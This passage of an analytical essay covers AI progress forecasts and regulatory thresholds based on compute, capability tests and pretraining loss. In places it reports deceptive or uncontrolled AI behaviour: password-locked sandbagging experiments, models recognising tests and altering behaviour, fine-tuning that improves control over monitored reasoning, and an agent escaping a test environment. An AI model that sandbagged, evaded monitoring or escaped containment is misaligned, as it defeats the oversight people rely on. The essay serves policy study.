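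Yudkowsky objected to the approach itself. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how fast knowledge of AI improves, and how much compute is needed at each level of knowledge. Only the growth of compute makes a neat graph, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast. He was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain, partly because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another in the same time.

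At Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second, a brain does about 10²³ operations in 30 years. Developers have already used over 100 times as many to train a single model. This suggests that compute was a better guide to the last few years than Yudkowsky allowed, though it doesn't refute his claim about what is possible.

Yudkowsky also expected people to find a new paradigm well before 2050 if the existing one was going to take that long. Astral Codex Ten argues that no such shift has happened, since even the reasoning models of 2024 built on existing language models, but says he was right to expect earlier dates than Cotra. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that Yudkowsky's point about method is still valid, because estimating the compute required was the hard part and Cotra got it badly wrong. Nobody can check that estimate until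 someone builds such a system.

Cotra was right that progress would follow compute closely enough to measure, and Yudkowsky was right that a forecast based on compute can fail because of what it assumes about methods. Yudkowsky didn't offer a better number, but another critic, Marius Hobbhahn, came closer to doing so. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster, and pointed out that Cotra had given uncertain quantities single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident.

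### Whether compute would hold back automated research

Forecasters disagree about what happens when AI does most AI research. One possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve their own software, the better systems would improve it faster, and progress would accelerate without more chips.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, think an intelligence explosion is possible in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Much depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once research is fully automated, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. These come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who warn in *The software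 intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that work on the question has used flawed data and models.

Those figures assume that nothing else gets in the way. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets out the objection with a formula that economists use for factories:

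speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is research labour, both relative to today's level. The parameter ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and no amount of labour can push progress past a ceiling while compute stays fixed. The table keeps K at 1.

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
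|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI applied an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, an unlimited number of brilliant automated researchers would speed up progress only sixfold, and the speedup would fade as good ideas became harder to find. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

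Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. This is a good reason to distrust the estimated ceiling, but it doesn't show that the real ceiling is higher. He also notes that factory data measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a small survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

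Bottlenecks also tend to be weaker over longer periods, because firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson argues that AI researchers who think very fast could do this in days or weeks. They might also find ways to improve AI with few large experiments, such as by making better use of existing models. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited talent could design much better experiments, stop bad ones early and make code much more efficient.

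Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the largest training runs, and that these would still need as much compute. Davidson responds that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving.

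A weakness of that response is that an experiment using 1 percent of a developer's compute was much larger in 2025 than in 2015. Researchers may have managed with smaller fractions because the absolute size of their experiments kept growing, which it would not do on a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson concluded that ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. He estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, there would be an intelligence explosion, which he defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

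The attempt to measure ρ for AI has been inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic economic model, compute and labour were substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of the leading AI models, the two became complements. Chan and colleagues therefore call the evidence mixed and say the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

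### Past gains and fixed compute

Scale-dependent improvements create a separate problem by distorting the estimate of r. Forecasters usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If new methods help only as compute grows, past efficiency gains overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases.

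Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses projections by Gundlach and colleagues to compare algorithmic progress with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer.

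In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Davidson accepted that the usual estimates of r are too high and proposed a correction. His example uses invented numbers to compare a company's methods from 2025 and 2026.

| | Usual measurement | Corrected for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
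| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

Researchers usually test the new methods at the new, larger scale, but the corrected measurement requires training them with the previous year's compute, as researchers would have to if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Davidson thinks the real effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. With his invented numbers, if a company measures once a year, the correction lowers r by 24 percent. That would take an estimate of 1.2 down to 0.9 and change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. If the company measured every three months and the bias shrank in proportion, r would fall by only about 7 percent, to 1.1.

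This depends on a guess about what companies do privately. Public estimates lack this protection. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, fitted a single trend to models from 2012 to 2023. Frequent measurement also corrects only for the growth in compute between finding a method and testing it. It doesn't correct for the help researchers got from searching at a larger scale each year, where different methods work and their advantages are easier to see. With fixed compute, they would keep searching at the same scale and might run out of good ideas sooner.

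Small corrections matter because the central estimates are so close to the threshold for an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an explosion that requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do more research per unit of compute. The central estimate for the return on efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so 49 percent is probably too high if either shortage is serious.

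Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at 9 percent for recent models and think it is rising. But they calculate the threshold from the historical rate of algorithmic progress without adjusting it. If holding compute fixed would halve that rate, as Forethought's figures suggest, the threshold would be about 30 percent.

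Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that if different methods become useful at each level of compute, the past is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at the next level. If an explosion began after another large increase in compute, many new methods might be available to sustain it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. A company could also test the effect of scale by limiting the size of one group's experiments for a year, letting another group's grow as usual, and comparing how well both groups' methods work at the original scale.

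## What it means for safety thresholds

A safety threshold is a level above which an AI model is subject to extra duties. Like forecasters, the people who set it have to judge what limits AI. A compute threshold is useful only if training compute gives a fair idea of how dangerous a model could be. A capability threshold relies on tests of what the model can do, and a result below the threshold is reassuring only if no easy change of method will soon lift the model above it.

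*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why rules based on pretraining suited regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments could see which companies were preparing them. Regulators could also use scaling laws to roughly predict what a run would produce. Both advantages depend on new abilities coming mainly from scale.

### The current laws

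Three laws on advanced models use a compute threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model before release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
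| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The European rule is more flexible than the American ones. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer can argue against it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has a large number of users or does well on benchmarks, and can change the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Both laws count the compute used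 for fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

### A lower threshold for biology

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and about models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The lower threshold was based on the assumption that a specialised model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute. That is plausible, since such a model doesn't use its compute to learn French or programming. But the order was also based on the assumption that biological models are more worrying when they are trained with more compute. The evidence for that is weak, as suggested by the ESM-2 protein models that stopped improving with size.

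The choice of training data may matter more than compute. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 20 times the old threshold of 10²³. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model does badly on them. A much smaller model trained on those viruses could be more useful to an attacker and still fall below the threshold.

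### For and against counting compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a careful case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, when there is no model to test yet. Compute is also easy to measure, outsiders can partly check it through chip purchases and cloud records, and using less of it generally makes a model less capable. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and universities from regulation. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They did not think it should determine on its own which safeguards a model needs.

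Sara Hooker replied that year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, and better data, fine-tuning and access to tools add a great deal of ability for very little training compute. She wrote that if governments use thresholds at all, regulators should adjust them as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

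The two sides agree that compute is a poor measure of danger but disagree about whether it is good enough for a first filter. False alarms are tolerable in a first filter because closer evaluation will show which models are harmless. Misses are much worse, since nobody further examines the models it lets through. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore holds only if dangerous models below the threshold are rare, and new methods can make them common.

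Toby Ord further objected in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below the threshold can match one above it if developers let it compute for longer when it answers. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ for anyone willing to pay for the extra compute. The cost per answer limits how many people can use such an ability, but it would not stop a government or a rich criminal group.

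### A model just under the line

Suppose a company trains its only large model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10. The model performs like one trained by the old method with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is eight times the American threshold, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on the company. The EU presumption does apply. It would not apply to a model trained by the new method with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though that model would perform like one trained by the old method with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

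A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year because algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, which is roughly the recent rate in Epoch AI's figures, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP of training when a law passed takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and that this threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

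According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the disclosure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. backslashN thought it was bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

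If some of Anthropic's models fell below the compute threshold in SB 53, the company would still be a frontier developer and would still have to publish a safety framework. But some duties attach to individual models, and those might not apply. The law defines a critical safety incident by reference to frontier models, so an incident with a model below the threshold need not count. McCandlish said that the recommended lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible, though the efficiency claim also flatters the company.

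According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single run. It would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A threshold on a company's total research compute would therefore apply to such a developer, while a threshold on each run would not.

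Lowering the compute threshold is an imperfect remedy if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the best new methods help most at large scale. A legislator who cuts the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP because new methods give a tenfold gain at 10²⁶ assumes that they give the same gain at 10²⁵. If the gain there is only threefold, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP performs like an older one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, so the new threshold covers weaker models than intended.

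### Tests and the margin above them

Capability thresholds avoid this problem because they are based on direct tests of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities, such as helping people with basic technical training to build biological weapons, would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. A test might have novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

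Such a test shows what a model can do at the time, with the prompts and tools the testers used. Developers' early frameworks used measures of effective compute to allow for later improvement. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It also set the warning threshold about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning progress.

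Later versions rely less on fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated system with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports.

Whether a sixfold margin is enough depends on how much a model can still improve after training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and two colleagues collected estimates of the gains from better prompts, tools, fine-tuning and programs that let a model act as an agent. Most of these improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

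A sixfold margin would have covered one typical improvement. Two fivefold improvements would give a 25-fold gain if they combined fully, although Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that separate gains often overlap. Gains also differ by task, and an improvement that helps a model use a web browser may not help it with chemistry.

These estimates predate reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability score began rising 90 percent faster in 2024, around the time those models arrived. A developer who set a margin in 2023 based on prompts and tools would have had little reason to allow for this speedup.

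A developer who discovers a better method can retest the model before releasing an update. Retesting helps much less once the model's parameters have been published or stolen, because anyone who has them can apply newer methods and the developer can't add safeguards. The margin for an open model should therefore cover all the improvements people might make while it remains in use, whereas the margin for a closed model only has to last until the next test.

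### Drawing out what a model can do

Testers also have to bring out the abilities a model already has, which they call elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and for agents with optimised tools, prompts and supporting programs. It predicted that at the start of 2026 the agents with little elicitation would solve 54 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, and the optimised agents 87 percent. A developer who tested a model only with little elicitation could place it well below a threshold that it would cross with better elicitation.

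In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues measured how well fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities. They trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and reinforcement learning often worked without any. This is encouraging for testers who can fine-tune a model, but the experiment concerned abilities the models already had. However thoroughly testers use this year's methods, they can't measure what next year's will add, so a margin is still necessary.

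Test results are also becoming harder to trust. METR's *Notes* describe experiments from November 2026 on 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it. Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but in another experiment, a small amount of fine-tuning raised four models' ability to control that reasoning from 2.9 to 8.8 percent on tasks unlike those they had trained on.

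### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure between compute and test scores. When Pachocki published the company's loss record in November 2026, he suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on ways to check each other's safety claims.

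On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed limits on how much smarter than people AI can become. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki did not know what they would be. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the rate METR measured since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching that range would have taken about a year and a half. Anyone who still believed in the 2025 plateau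 would have thought there was plenty of time to negotiate.

Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss accounts for better pretraining methods. In the example of the company just under the compute threshold, the new method would lower the loss, so a loss limit could cover the model. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this argument in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, which noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

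Loss per token isn't directly comparable between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this, provided that both companies use the same test text.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

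| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly on another objective, such as text diffusion. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost developers almost nothing. But to get a low capability score, they would have to sell a worse product or lie.

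*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity but still be very capable. A subtler trick would be harder to spot, such as giving one token in 20 a tenth of the probability it should have. That would add ln 10 / 20, or about 0.12, to the average loss, which is roughly nine months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to check for hidden abilities.

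The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward teaches a model to misbehave. He cites four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is thin, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. That was one of Pachocki's reasons for wanting a limit on pretraining.

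Larsen and colleagues argue that under most limits on results, researchers keep finding better methods that they are not allowed to use. Imposing such a limit therefore means deliberately creating latent scalability. If efficiency triples each year and a limit lasts two years, the first company to break it could improve as much as if its compute had suddenly grown ninefold. So could anyone who stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the proposal, because the delay provides time and companies could add restrictions on research later.

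The available measures respond to different kinds of progress.

| What improves | Compute threshold | Limit on loss | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training run | Registers it | Registers it | Registers it after training |
| Pretraining method | Misses it | Registers it | Registers it after training |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts only the compute used | Misses it | Registers it after training |
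| Tools or longer answers after release | Misses it | Misses it | Registers it only if someone tests again |

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out some of those records, including how the company divides its compute, and says outside evaluators will get access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A mix of measures is harder to game but gives companies more to dispute. Neither company has named a number at which it would stop.

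### When a threshold is too low

Everything so far favours low thresholds and wide margins, but these also have drawbacks. In 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator with a small staff would have to skim most of the files. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year. This threshold adjusts as the field changes, as Hooker recommended. But it also rises whenever someone exceeds the largest run so far, even if the models that drop below it are as dangerous as before.

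False alarms at a capability threshold affect users. Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for biological weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule this out. Such safeguards include filters that sometimes refuse legitimate questions from biologists. Stopping work altogether is far more disruptive. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and Constantin quotes the company as saying it did so "at a real competitive cost".

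How low a threshold should be depends on the cost of the duty it triggers and on how likely methods are to improve. Suppose 100 models fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a review costs $2 million per model, and reviews prevent half of all disasters. Suppose also that each disaster does $1 billion of damage, the amount that makes a risk catastrophic under SB 53. If one model in 500 would cause a disaster without a review, the reviews cost $200 million but prevent only $100 million of damage on average.

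If there is also a 30 percent chance that a new method will appear while these models are in use and raise the risk to one in 50, the reviews prevent about $370 million of damage on average and are clearly worthwhile. In this example, which uses invented figures, a regulator who assumed that methods would not change would not have required the reviews.
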